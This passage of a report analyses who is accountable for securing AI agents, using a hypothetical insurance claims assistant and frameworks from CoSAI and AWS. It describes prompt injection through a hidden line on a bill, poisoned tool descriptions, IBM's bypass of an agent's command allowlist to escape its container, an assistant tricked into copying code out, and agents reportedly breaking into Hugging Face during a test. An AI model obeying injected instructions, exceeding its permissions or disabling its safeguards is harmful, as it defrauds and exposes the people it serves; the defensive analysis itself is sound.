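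Microsoft's division of responsibility has no row for retrieved documents. It puts the index and the connections to data sources in the application layer, but data governance in the usage layer, which is always the customer's responsibility. The permissions on a file therefore have to pass from one layer to the other.

#### Testing the SaaS answer

The claims assistant is a SaaS product for the insurer, so CoSAI's row makes the software firm answer for whatever the assistant retrieves. Suppose the insurer connects its own SharePoint folders and a clerk then reads the fraud team's notes. There are at least four possible causes:

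| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The insurer had left the fraud folder open to all staff, and the assistant copied that permission correctly | The insurer |
| The insurer had restricted the folder, but the firm's program did not copy the restriction | The software firm |
| The insurer restricted the folder this morning, and the index still has last night's permissions | Whoever chose the update schedule |
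| The firm sent the right permissions and identity, but the search service ignored them | The cloud host |

The row has the same answer for all four cases. That answer is clearly right in the second case. It is defensible in the fourth, because the firm chose the host and the insurer has no contract with the host. It is mostly wrong in the first, because the firm can see that the folder is open to everyone but doesn't know whether "Team notes 3" contains fraud investigations or a staff rota.

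Other parts of CoSAI's framework give a better answer by making a SaaS customer responsible for data governance and classification, much as in the case of the leaking chatbot. On that reading, the insurer is accountable for the open folder. In a dispute, a software firm and an insurer could each quote the part of the framework that favours it.

CoSAI's guidance on agents comes closest to settling the matter. Under it, the application developer must limit what an agent retrieves to the minimum its task requires, and the organisation sets the rules on which kinds of information are allowed. This gives the software firm some responsibility even in the first case. An assistant that answers clerks' questions about cover doesn't need the fraud team's folder, so the firm shouldn't have indexed that folder just because its program could open it.

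The firm could also catch many such mistakes with little effort by writing one feature for all its customers. Before the first indexing, its program could list every folder that all staff can open and prompt the insurer to confirm each one. The insurer would still be accountable for its answers.

The provider can also fail careful customers. In February 2026, *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot* (Banerjee, 2026) quoted a service notice saying that Copilot chat was incorrectly processing emails labelled confidential. Those customers had classified their data, as the published divisions of responsibility require, but the product did not respect the label.

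The insurer can check for this kind of failure without seeing any code. It could put a harmless file containing an invented word in a restricted folder, then ask the assistant about that word from an account without access. If the assistant finds the file, the firm's program or the host's service isn't applying the restriction. Repeating the test after every update would help, because an update can break a working filter. The test can't reveal a folder that the insurer itself left open, since the assistant would be following the insurer's own rule. Someone at the insurer has to read the list of open folders to find that mistake.

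## Who answers for what an agent does with its tools

A retrieved document can mislead the claims assistant or expose a secret, but a payment tool lets the assistant pay out the insurer's money, which is harder to undo than a wrong answer. Amazon and the Coalition for Secure AI both grade agents by how freely they act. Amazon uses the grade to decide how strict the safeguards should be, while the Coalition also uses it to decide who is accountable.

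### One payment from the bill to the bank

The plumber charged €340, and the hidden line on his bill tells the model to approve €500. Assume that the insurer owns the payment system and has given the software firm a key to it, a string of characters that the assistant's program sends with each request. The instruction passes through five stages before money leaves the account:

| Stage | What happens | Who could have stopped it |
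|---|---|---|
| Text | Software extracts the bill's text, including the hidden line | The orchestration provider, by discarding text that a reader can't see |
| Model's decision | The model outputs a request to pay €500 | The model provider, by training the model to ignore instructions in documents, though this works only some of the time |
| Orchestration | Software reads the request and calls the payment tool | The software firm, by comparing the amount with the visible total |
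| Credential | The program attaches its key | The insurer, by issuing a key that can prepare payments but not release them |
| Payment system | The system accepts the key, finds the amount within the limit and pays | The insurer, by holding payments until someone has matched them to the bills |

The software firm's comparison is probably the cheapest of these safeguards. A text-recognition program reads the total from a picture of the page, where white text on white paper doesn't show. A line of code then compares that total with the amount the model has requested, and the payment stops because €500 is more than €340. The check would also catch a model that had misread the bill. It wouldn't catch a plumber who openly charges €500 for €340 of work, which is a kind of fraud insurers faced long before they had AI.

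The key causes a different problem, because a policyholder who cannot pay claims herself can type a message to a program that can. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks a permission can get the program to use its own. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an overview of the company's scheme for agents, warns against this and recommends passing on the identity of whoever made the request. The assistant should already do so when it searches the claims database. The payment system could then refuse a request from the policyholder to pay her neighbour's claim.

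Delegated identity requires work from three companies. The software firm has to supply the policyholder's identity, the orchestration provider's software has to pass it on, and the insurer's payment system has to check it. Delegated identity still wouldn't stop the €500 payment, because the policyholder is entitled to a payment on this claim.

### Amazon's four scopes for agents

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which AWS published in November 2025, starts by distinguishing agency from autonomy. Agency is the range of actions an agent may take, including which systems it can reach and what it can change in them. Autonomy is how far it can decide and act without a person stepping in. An agent that can pay any amount but needs a clerk's approval each time has high agency and low autonomy. Agency requires permissions and boundaries, while autonomy requires oversight.

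AWS illustrates its four scopes with an assistant that arranges meetings. The last column applies them to claims:

| Scope | Meeting assistant | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting | Tells a clerk what the policy covers |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves | Prepares a payment and makes it once a clerk approves |
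| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time after the user asks for a meeting | Pays a claim after a policyholder submits it |
| 4. Full agency | Notices in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet, and books a time without anyone asking | Notices reports of a flood, then opens and pays claims without anyone asking |

The hypothetical claims assistant is in Scope 3 because a person starts each task and nobody has to approve the payment. AWS wants a Scope 3 agent to remain aligned with the original human intent, which makes sense when an employee starts the task. But a claimant is outside the insurer and may be trying to defraud it, so the assistant has to put the insurer's rules ahead of the claimant's wishes.

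AWS lists safeguards for every scope under six security dimensions. For the claims assistant, they mean roughly this:

| Dimension | What it requires of the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Identity context | It has an identity of its own and shows which policyholder it is acting for |
| Data, memory and state protection | Nobody can plant false information that it will remember when it handles later claims |
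| Audit and logging | It leaves a record of each action and of the reasoning that led to it |
| Agent and model controls | Its tools run in isolation from other systems |
| Agency perimeters and policies | Software checks its limits while it runs |
| Orchestration | Software controls which tools it can use and in what order |

The insurer can use the matrix to judge how much protection the assistant needs. But the matrix has no column for who should provide each safeguard, so the insurer then has to agree on that with the software firm.

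Some entries are also a poor fit for payments. The limits are fixed in Scope 1, but by Scope 4 AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation". If software can raise a payment limit by itself, an attacker can try to make it do so. AWS adds that a Scope 4 agent must never operate outside its designed purpose, and a payment limit could be a boundary that stays fixed.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that agency and autonomy rise together across the four scopes, although AWS defines them separately. For example, an agent might watch all transactions for fraud and start its own investigations but be unable to block a payment. It would be highly independent but unable to change anything, so it fits none of the scopes well. Huang also rejects the name "no agency" for Scope 1, because a read-only agent still chooses what to search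 for and could gather far more personal data than its task requires.

Huang instead proposes a grid that classifies agents by access (read-only, write-only or read-write) and independence (low, medium or high). This is an improvement, but Huang then numbers the levels of each from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two numbers to get a risk score. The fraud-watching agent scores 1 × 3 = 3. An assistant that can read and pay claims, but needs a clerk to approve every action, scores 3 × 1 = 3. Since Huang considers these risks fundamentally different, the insurer would learn more from the two separate numbers than from their product.

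### The Coalition's levels L0 to L5

CoSAI adapted its six levels of autonomy from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The levels determine who is accountable for the agent's behaviour:

| Level | The human's role | Claims assistant | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0. No automation | Does everything | Answers a clerk's questions | The user or the user's organisation |
| L1. Human-initiated | Starts each action | Looks up one claim when a clerk asks | The user or the user's organisation |
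| L2. Human-approved | Approves plans | Pays once a clerk approves | Application builder |
| L3. Human-supervised | Actively monitors | Pays within limits while someone watches | Application builder |
| L4. Human on the loop | Handles exceptions | Pays routine claims and sends odd ones to a clerk | Application builder and orchestration provider |
| L5. Full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Makes decisions across claims, pricing and fraud | Application builder and orchestration provider |

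Suppliers have duties even at levels where they are not accountable. At L0 and L1, the builder must provide an interface that helps the user make informed decisions. At L2 and L3, the orchestration provider must supply reliable monitoring and enforcement, which the builder configures. At L4, the provider becomes jointly accountable, despite CoSAI's rule of one accountable party. Even then, the insurer remains accountable for defining where the agent may act alone, when it must pass a case to a person and how people can intervene.

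Accountability shifts to the builder at L2, which is surprising because a clerk approves every payment and could refuse any of them. The shift makes sense for the doctored bill, since the clerk sees only blank paper where the instruction is, and it makes her less likely to become a liability sink. But if the bill plainly said €340 and she approved €500 without looking, the insurer should answer for her mistake. CoSAI's wording allows this, because it makes the builder accountable for "agent behavior", which need not include the clerk's mistakes.

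CoSAI also requires that people can intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. The builder has to build the mechanism, and the insurer is accountable for the rules and training. CoSAI's example has five tiers:

| Tier | Trigger | Response | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Minor breach of a threshold | Soft guidance | No deadline | Software |
| T2 | Agent nears a boundary | Redirect the agent | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
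| T3 | Breach of policy | Pause and review | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| T4 | Safety violation | Halt | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | "Existential risk" | Emergency shutdown | Immediate | Security chief or another executive |

An instant bank transfer in euros takes at most ten seconds, so even a T4 halt might stop only the next payment. The tiers help limit how long a failure lasts, but preventing the first bad payment requires a check that runs before it.

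Three rows of CoSAI's prompt table cover the text an agent uses to plan, call tools and coordinate several steps. In all three, the customer is responsible under IaaS, the orchestration provider under PaaS and the application developer under SaaS. For the claims assistant, this means the orchestration provider answers to the software firm, which answers to the insurer.

The orchestration provider may supply the template that lists the available tools, but the software firm writes the description of its own payment tool. If the firm uses that description to tell the model to pay whatever amount appears on a bill, the firm should answer for it.

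CoSAI is inconsistent about who is responsible for securing an agent's tools. In one place it gives the orchestration provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution, but its tables list the application developer as accountable for plugins and safety systems, and give the provider only a supporting role. Both could be right if the provider builds the mechanism that blocks a tool call and the developer decides which calls to block.

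### The same agent under both schemes

The claims assistant stays in Amazon's Scope 3 whether or not the insurer's staff monitor it. In the Coalition's scheme, it is at L3 if staff actively monitor its payments and at L4 if they handle only the exceptions. The orchestration provider shares accountability at L4 but not at L3. The insurer could therefore make the provider share accountability by having staff stop monitoring payments and handle only the exceptions, even though the provider's software would be the same and the provider might never hear about the change.

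This is a serious problem for the premise that more autonomy moves responsibility towards suppliers. The insurer would save two salaries and increase the risk, and a supplier that had no say in the decision would answer for part of the result. The premise is partly right, because nobody at the insurer can stop a payment that nobody there sees. The suppliers' software is then the main protection left, and the suppliers can usually prevent faults in it at the lowest cost.

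But the insurer still sets the limits on what the assistant may do, and the suppliers control how reliably those limits are enforced. If the assistant pays €5,000 despite a limit of €500, the limit failed, and whoever built and ran it should answer for that, however autonomous the assistant is. If it pays €500 on a €340 bill, the payment is within the limit, so the insurer has to answer for allowing unchecked payments of that size, and the software firm may have to explain why its assistant was so easy to fool.

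#### Choosing the limit

Allowing unchecked payments can be reasonable. Suppose the assistant pays 10,000 claims a year, ten of the bills contain hidden instructions, and two of those bills each add €160 to the payment. The insurer would lose €320 a year. Having a clerk check each claim for two minutes would take 333 hours and cost about €10,000 at €30 an hour.

But attackers copy what works. With 313 doctored bills a year, the loss would slightly exceed the clerk's cost, so hiring her would pay for itself if she caught them all. The insurer can decide how much risk to accept, but to compare the loss with the clerk's cost it needs the one-in-five success rate, which the software firm can best measure.

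People can disagree about what caused a failure when the agent's permissions and its behaviour both contributed. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked an AWS outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI". Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, objects that the agent had a human operator's permissions in a system that relied on a colleague asking "are you sure?" Both explanations could be true. Amazon was using its own agent, so it had no outside supplier to blame, but a software firm with a similar outage would have one.

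#### Making the limit hold

Suppose the insurer also sets a sensible daily limit of €5,000, but the supplier's software adds up the payments only once an hour. Because of this delay, an assistant that can pay €500 every ten seconds could send out €180,000, 36 times the limit, before the first check.

Cloud spending limits can take effect too late to prevent large bills. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) points out that AWS's automatic budget actions wait for the next refresh of the budget data, so a thief with a stolen key could keep spending for hours. AWS logs the thief's requests within minutes, but their cost appears in the billing data about a day later. Tom's Hardware reports that an attacker who found a forgotten public key ran up an $18,000 bill for a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. A malfunctioning agent can spend just as quickly. The customer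 can choose a lower cap but cannot make the host enforce it sooner.

theCUBE Research's *Beyond Shared Responsibility* proposes a similar division. The vendor owns the integrity of its platform, including safe defaults and a way to recover the product. The customer owns the business intent, which covers how much authority it delegates and how much risk it accepts. They share tasks such as agreeing on approval thresholds and coordinating containment.

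The analysis by theCUBE emphasises actions that are authorised but inappropriate, such as an agent with valid access to customer records and email sending the records to the wrong person. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The analysis first describes the break-in as unauthorised and later lists it as authorised but inappropriate. The first description is right, because the agents exploited vulnerabilities and stole credentials. The distinction matters because narrower permissions might prevent the misdirected email, while stopping a break-in requires limits that the agents can't break.

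theCUBE Research also argues that a company should consider how easily it can reverse an agent's actions before deciding how much authority to delegate. Restoring yesterday's claims database would not bring back the money, and cancelling every payment since yesterday would punish honest policyholders. The insurer could instead hold each payment for an hour before releasing it. Few policyholders would mind, and during that hour it could cancel a mistake at almost no cost.

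### Tool connectors and the credentials they hold

The software firm could use a ready-made connector to the payment system instead of writing its own. One example is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a list of tools, with a description of each, and carries out the agent's calls to them. Any agent that supports the protocol can use the server, so a payment company can write one for all its customers, but a stranger can also write and publish one.

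Where the connector comes from affects who can check it, who can change it and who holds the key to the payment system:

| Connector | Who vets it | Who updates it | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software firm writes and runs it | The software firm | The software firm | The software firm |
| The software firm runs published code | The software firm, which can read the code | The author writes updates and the firm installs them | The software firm |
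| Another company runs it | The software firm, but only from the outside | The other company | Usually the other company |

Vetting has to cover the tools' descriptions as well as their code, because the descriptions become part of the model's input. A malicious server could put an instruction in a description and influence the model before the agent calls any tool. On managed agent platforms, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for selecting and configuring the tools, and the provider responsible for supplying the catalog and connectors.

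Many companies do little to vet the outside tools and data their agents connect to. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, about 14 percent of organisations let agents make these connections through MCP without any restriction. Most of the rest keep a list of approved connections, but only 49 percent of the organisations with a list have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. A list that nobody maintains may include a connector that has changed hands since it was approved.

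Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's security consulting business, describes malicious "skills" (add-on packages) for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. In February, VirusTotal found some that looked like helpful automation but installed backdoors or stole data. Mandiant recommends automated scanning. The operator of a catalog could scan each package once for everybody, which would take less work than having every software firm scan it, but the firm should still decide whether its assistant needs the package.

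An update can make a firm's vetting of a tool out of date. If another company runs the connector, the tool's behaviour may change without the software firm installing anything. A firm that runs its own copy can stay on a version it has tested, but then it has to install security fixes itself. Companies also disagree about who must fix a flaw in a connector.

The credentials are often OAuth tokens. A company approves access once, and the connector receives a token that lets its holder use the approved part of the company's account without a password. This is safer than sharing the password, because the token can have narrow permissions and the company can cancel it. But many tokens last a long time, and a connector that serves many companies may hold tokens for all of them.

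#### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used a stolen collection of such OAuth tokens to copy records from accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, the software company Salesloft's chatbot for sales websites, which could connect to its users' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations.

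The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys, which could give them access to more systems. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen data, much of which was text from support requests. A customer who had pasted a key into a support request had trusted Cloudflare with it and may never have heard of Salesloft, but Cloudflare stored the request at Salesforce, where Salesloft's Drift could read it.

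The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's platform or misbehavior by a model. Autonomy levels would have done little to help divide the duties here, because the important facts were who held the tokens and what the tokens gave access to. Salesloft had failed to protect them. Cloudflare still told its customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose, which was right because those customers had no contract with Salesloft.

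Okta, which sells login services, was also a target. It said the token the attackers stole from Salesloft had failed because Okta allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses. Okta chose that limit, and Salesforce's software enforced it.

### What testers and investigators have found

Security researchers at IBM tested two proprietary agent systems in 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems had the same weaknesses as open-source agents, even though companies review their own products more strictly.

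The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs software bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. When a project's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, examines a copy of the code and proposes a repair. Anyone who could file a bug report could attack the assistant. The researchers hid instructions in a link with no visible text. Because GitHub formats reports before displaying them, the owner saw an ordinary report, but the assistant read the raw version and followed the instructions.

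The assistant could also run system commands from a list its developers had approved. One of these, "find", searches for files but can also run other programs. The developers had blocked "-exec", an option that does this, but overlooked "-ok", which does the same after asking for confirmation. The researchers supplied the confirmation automatically and took control of the container, the supposedly isolated environment in which the assistant ran. From there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other customers' code.

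The second product was a platform on which customers build their own agents. When the researchers asked for code that would give them remote control of the host's environment, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. They could also run code through a debugging screen without involving the model. The environment did not restrict outgoing connections and kept files from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

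The suppliers of the GitHub assistant and the agent-building platform both left users with a duty that they could not perform. The GitHub assistant's team said that an owner who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the owner could hardly consent to instructions that GitHub's display had hidden. The agent-building platform had few restrictions because its developers assumed that customers would add safeguards before using their agents in production. Customers could restrict their own agents, but only the platform's operator could isolate its containers from each other.

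Eykholt and colleagues recommend four basic safeguards for every agent:

- Run the agent's code in an isolated environment with minimal permissions and restricted network access.
- Decide access for each tool call from its context, including who is asking and whose data it concerns.
- Check the text that enters the agent, its tool requests and its output.
- Log the agent's intermediate steps as well as its effects on other systems.

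They add that developers too often rely for security on vague prompts to the model or on users who can't assess the risk. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as secure environments that a developer can add with a simple call. That would help a small software firm, but someone would have to maintain the protections. Two unnamed products are too few to estimate how common these flaws are. The researchers also had access to the GitHub assistant's code, though they believe a determined attacker could have managed without it.

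A February 2026 review of OpenClaw's code found that it has many safeguards but usually runs with all the permissions of the person who installed it, and that its main session is not isolated by default. An injected instruction could in theory make it rewrite its own settings and turn the safeguards off. Its permission rules apply at several levels with a complicated order of precedence, so users can easily write a rule that doesn't do what they intended. A supplier that gives users control over permissions should therefore make the effect of each setting clear.

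#### Mandiant's cases

Mandiant's report describes a real intrusion at a company that sells online software. An attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and after someone accepted the recommendation, the attacker stole the developer's GitHub tokens. The Shai-Hulud worm, a self-copying program, then spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, stealing secrets and source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected another employee who installed it.

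The coding assistant did what such assistants normally do, and the developer had the right to install packages. Mandiant's remedies mostly change the environment the assistant runs in. A company should check recommended packages against an approved list, keep long-lived tokens where the assistant can't read them, and route all downloads through an internal store. The company that uses the assistant has to do most of this, because the assistant's supplier doesn't control its network or know which packages it has approved.

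*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another finding from the report, in which Mandiant's testers told an internal assistant it was part of an authorised security exercise and gave it a token for an outside GitHub account. The assistant copied sensitive code to that account. The company had restricted which websites the assistant could reach, but had allowed GitHub because its own code was there.

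A claims assistant could have the same gap. A rule that it may contact only the insurer's payment system doesn't restrict whose bank account receives the money. The rule also has to limit which accounts the assistant can pay through that system, and the insurer is the one that knows which accounts belong to its policyholders.

Mandiant's cases show that an attacker can do a lot of damage with permissions that somebody granted on purpose. We can't tell from them how often agents cause harm, because they come from companies that had already had a breach or had paid Mandiant to look for weaknesses.

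### Limits outside the model

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for advice on securing agents. Amazon's reply, summarised in AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, recommends that companies start with fixed rules enforced outside the model, a barrier AWS calls a "security box". A separate program that checks every tool call applies the same rules even if prompt injection overrides the model's instructions.

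The argument is strong, but a fixed rule enforced outside the model can still fail. The approved list of commands in IBM's first test was such a rule, and "find" got past it. A system command has so many options that a list of forbidden ones is likely to miss something. A payment request has only a few parts, such as a claim number, an amount and an account, and a program can check all of them. The software firm should therefore give the assistant a narrow payment tool instead of general access to the payment system.

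AWS also says that a person should make the final decision on financial transactions until the agent's record justifies more autonomy. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and it relaxes the approval requirement only for types of action with a good record. AWS warns against requiring approval for everything, because tired reviewers approve by reflex and then take the blame. By this standard, the insurer should have started by having clerks approve the assistant's payments.

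Even if the assistant handles 1,000 claims without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence calculation (3 divided by the number of trials). Over 10,000 claims a year, that would be about 30 wrong payments. If all 1,000 bills were honest, the results are no evidence of how the assistant treats doctored ones. To test that, the software firm would have to include some doctored bills in the trial and see whether the assistant and the clerk noticed them.

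Several parties can supply the outside limits:

| Limit | Who chooses it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may call only certain tools, with certain values | Software firm | Orchestration provider or cloud host, through a gateway that inspects each call |
| The assistant's program may connect only to approved addresses | Software firm | Cloud host |
| A payment may not exceed the visible total on the bill | Insurer and software firm | Software firm |
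| Payments go only to the account on file, once per claim, up to a daily total | Insurer | Insurer, in its payment system |

AWS sells a gateway of the kind in the first row as part of Bedrock AgentCore. It can inspect individual values in a tool call, so a rule could block any payment above €500. AWS has a commercial reason to recommend such products, but a small software firm would probably make more mistakes building its own. The firm would still have to write the rules, and the gateway protects only calls that go through it.

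Limits on money work best in the payment system. If a thief stole the assistant's key and sent requests from another computer, the requests might bypass the software firm's checks and Amazon's gateway, but the payment system would still reject a second payment on the same claim. It can also count each payment as it happens, which avoids the hourly delay. The insurer owns that system, so it can set these limits without waiting for a supplier. A clerk can test the basic limit by using the assistant's key to request a payment of €501.

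## How contracts, evidence and repairs make a division hold

The insurer can test the limits in its own payment system, but it relies on its suppliers for most other safeguards. A published division of duties doesn't oblige any of them to do the work. CoSAI says so about its own framework, which leaves penalties, liability and the duty to repair to law, contracts and company policy. CoSAI advises companies to agree on remedies in the contract at each boundary between suppliers. If the software firm has signed such a clause, the insurer can enforce it when the firm's filter stops working.

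### What suppliers promise in their terms

The five parties to the claims assistant probably have no contract that all of them have signed. The insurer has a contract with the software firm, which has separate contracts with its suppliers, mostly on the suppliers' standard terms.

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. In both documents, "customer" means the software firm. A new version of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026. It still limits what a customer can recover to twelve months' payments, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to such terms.

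| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Takes at least reasonable care of confidential information, including prompts and outputs | Follows its published security measures and supplies an independent audit report once a year on request |
| Incident notice | Customer must report a compromised account or an attack on it | Customer must report unauthorised access |
| Suspension | Anthropic may suspend the service during an attack and owes nothing for the resulting losses | OpenAI may suspend the service in an emergency but tries to keep the suspension narrow |
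| Limit on liability | Twelve months' fees, even for negligence | Twelve months' payments, except for gross negligence and a few other cases |
| Left to the customer | Judging whether outputs suit the use and where a person should review them | All use of outputs, and judging their accuracy |

The notice clauses would not cover the plumber's doctored bill, because nobody broke into an account. Both companies add a separate data processing addendum for personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that processes personal data for another company to report a breach to that company without undue delay. That duty would not cover a €160 overpayment that exposes nobody's data, so the software firm and the insurer need their own notice clause.

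Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its model will resist hidden instructions. Anthropic supplies its services "as is". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the user of its Dots agents and related features responsible for what the agents do, including any payments. The user must also set limits and review the agents' actions. CoSAI would shift accountability towards suppliers as an agent becomes more independent, but OpenAI's terms do not.

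The limits on liability matter most after a large failure. Suppose the software firm pays €24,000 a year for the model, and a failure costs €1,000,000. The firm could recover at most €24,000 from the model provider, or 2.4 percent of the loss, and only if it could show that the provider had broken a duty. If a precaution by the provider would cut the yearly risk of failure from 5 to 1 percent, the provider's expected liability to this customer would fall by only €960 (0.04 × €24,000), which wouldn't justify spending €10,000 on the precaution. But if the same precaution protected 1,000 similar customers, the provider would save €960,000. A limit on liability therefore does less harm when one precaution protects many customers.

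OpenAI's 2025 agreement normally bars customers from claiming indirect losses, such as lost profits, but allows these claims if OpenAI breaches its security promise. The total still cannot exceed twelve months' payments.

The software firm may also have to pay for claims by outsiders. Under the same agreement, the customer covers OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim about the customer's application. Anthropic's customers must similarly cover claims about the inputs they or their users supply, which for the software firm include the plumber's bill. Anthropic in turn covers claims that its service infringes somebody's intellectual property, a risk it can assess far better than its customers can.

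Model providers have a reasonable argument for these limits. Anthropic doesn't know whether a customer's program pays insurance claims or suggests recipes, and it charges both the same price per token. If it had to cover every possible loss, it would be charging the recipe company for the insurer's risk. That argument supports limiting how much the provider pays, but it is a weaker reason to promise nothing about how the model behaves. The provider could publish a measured rate of successful prompt injections and promise to report any increase.

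OpenAI asks for much more detail when it is the buyer. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* require a subcontractor that keeps customer data on its own systems to write a plan listing the types of data, each party's responsibilities, where the data goes and when the subcontractor will delete it. OpenAI must receive the plan at least 15 days before work with the data starts, and each team member must acknowledge it before seeing any of the data. The insurer could ask the software firm for a similar plan.

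The firm may promise the insurer more than it can recover from its own suppliers. If it accepts liability of up to €500,000 and can recover only €24,000, it may have to pay as much as €476,000 from its assets or insurance. The insurer should ask which it would use, because a firm with only €200,000 available couldn't pay a €500,000 claim.

### What evidence can prove

A contract is easier to enforce if the insurer can tell whether the firm has kept to it. CoSAI sorts evidence into five categories. For the claims assistant, each could prove something different:

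| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A policy that the firm screens every bill | The firm has accepted the duty | That anyone does the screening |
| Technical | The filter's settings | The filter was on when someone recorded them | That it catches white text, or that it is still on |
| Operational | A log of prompts, tool calls and payments | What the assistant read before it paid €500 | How it would handle a new attack |
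| Assessment | A test with 300 doctored bills | How often those attacks work on this version | How often others work, or how the next version will behave |
| Attestation | An outside auditor's report | Someone independent examined the listed controls | Anything about controls outside the auditor's scope |

Only the test directly measures the danger in the plumber's bill. Even if none of the 300 doctored bills succeeds, the true success rate for bills of that kind could be about 1 percent, by the same calculation as for the trial payments. An attacker who hides the instruction in a photograph instead of white text may succeed much more often.

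CoSAI also lists the minimum that a company should ask of each type of supplier:

| Supplier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Model cards, documents on training data, bias evaluations, results of simulated attacks, and a list of software components |
| Cloud host | A SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests, and commitments on incident response |
| Orchestration provider | Documents on agent behaviour and on how people can override it, and a SOC 2 Type II report |
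| Supplier of a finished AI application | Everything above that applies to its product |

In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent auditor describes how a company's controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic offers customers these reports through an online compliance centre. A good report might reassure the software firm that few Anthropic employees can access its prompts. It would not normally cover whether the model follows instructions contained in a bill.

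The insurer's supplier is the software firm, so the last row applies. The firm can forward its suppliers' documents, but it also has to produce evidence about the finished assistant, which none of those suppliers has tested.

CoSAI asks for more evidence as agents become more independent. If the insurer's staff monitor payments, it recommends testing the override mechanism every quarter. If they only handle exceptions, it recommends testing the off switch every month or after each deployment, and also testing each level of escalation. An insurer that stops monitoring to save two salaries would therefore have to spend some of the savings on tests.

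#### Using the questionnaire to buy an assistant

The questionnaire that accompanies the AI Controls Matrix is most useful before the insurer signs a contract. The insurer can send it to three competing firms, or look for their answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. Because all three answer the same questions, the insurer can quickly see that one has no plan for incidents.

At the registry's first level, the supplier answers the questions itself. A "yes" to a question about prompt injection could mean that the supplier has a filter with a measured miss rate, or only a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to be careful. The insurer can't check all 320 answers, but it could pick the 20 that concern payments, access to claims and hidden instructions, and ask for the test or log that supports each one.

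The insurer could then attach the firm's answers to the contract and require the firm to report any that change. A false answer would become a breach of contract. The firm would probably answer more cautiously, and some "yes" answers might become "partly", which would be more useful to the insurer.

### Which flaws suppliers accept as theirs

A supplier's duty to secure its product means little if the supplier doesn't accept responsibility for reported flaws. Many suppliers run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, and the rules show which flaws each supplier accepts. AI flaws fit these rules badly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI flaws often involve the probabilistic behaviour of a model and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

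| Company | What it accepts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2024) | Prompt injection that steals another user's data or uses another user's privileges | Extraction of the system prompt |
| Google (2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | Jailbreaks, and injections that affect only what the model writes |
| OpenAI (2026) | Injections that hijack its agents at least half the time and cause harm | Jailbreaks |
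| Anthropic (2026) | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Problems with the model's responses, including jailbreaks |

(A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to ignore its own safety rules.)

Microsoft rates a flaw by its effect. Under its November 2024 severity classification, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is "critical" if it requires no action from the victim, as with EchoLeak, and "important" if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the text of an answer, Microsoft handles the report separately as a content issue. Under its December 2024 rules, Microsoft's Copilot bounty paid only for flaws rated critical or important.

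Google probably judges prompt injections by their results, as Microsoft does, so an injection that only makes the model write something odd wouldn't qualify for a bounty. That would explain why press reports on Google's programme seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the example of a qualifying flaw in which an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door.

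OpenAI (2026) also requires an injection to work at least 50 percent of the time to qualify for its Safety Bug Bounty. The threshold helps the staff who have to reproduce each report, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a doctored bill works one time in five, a fraudster who submits ten of them has an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

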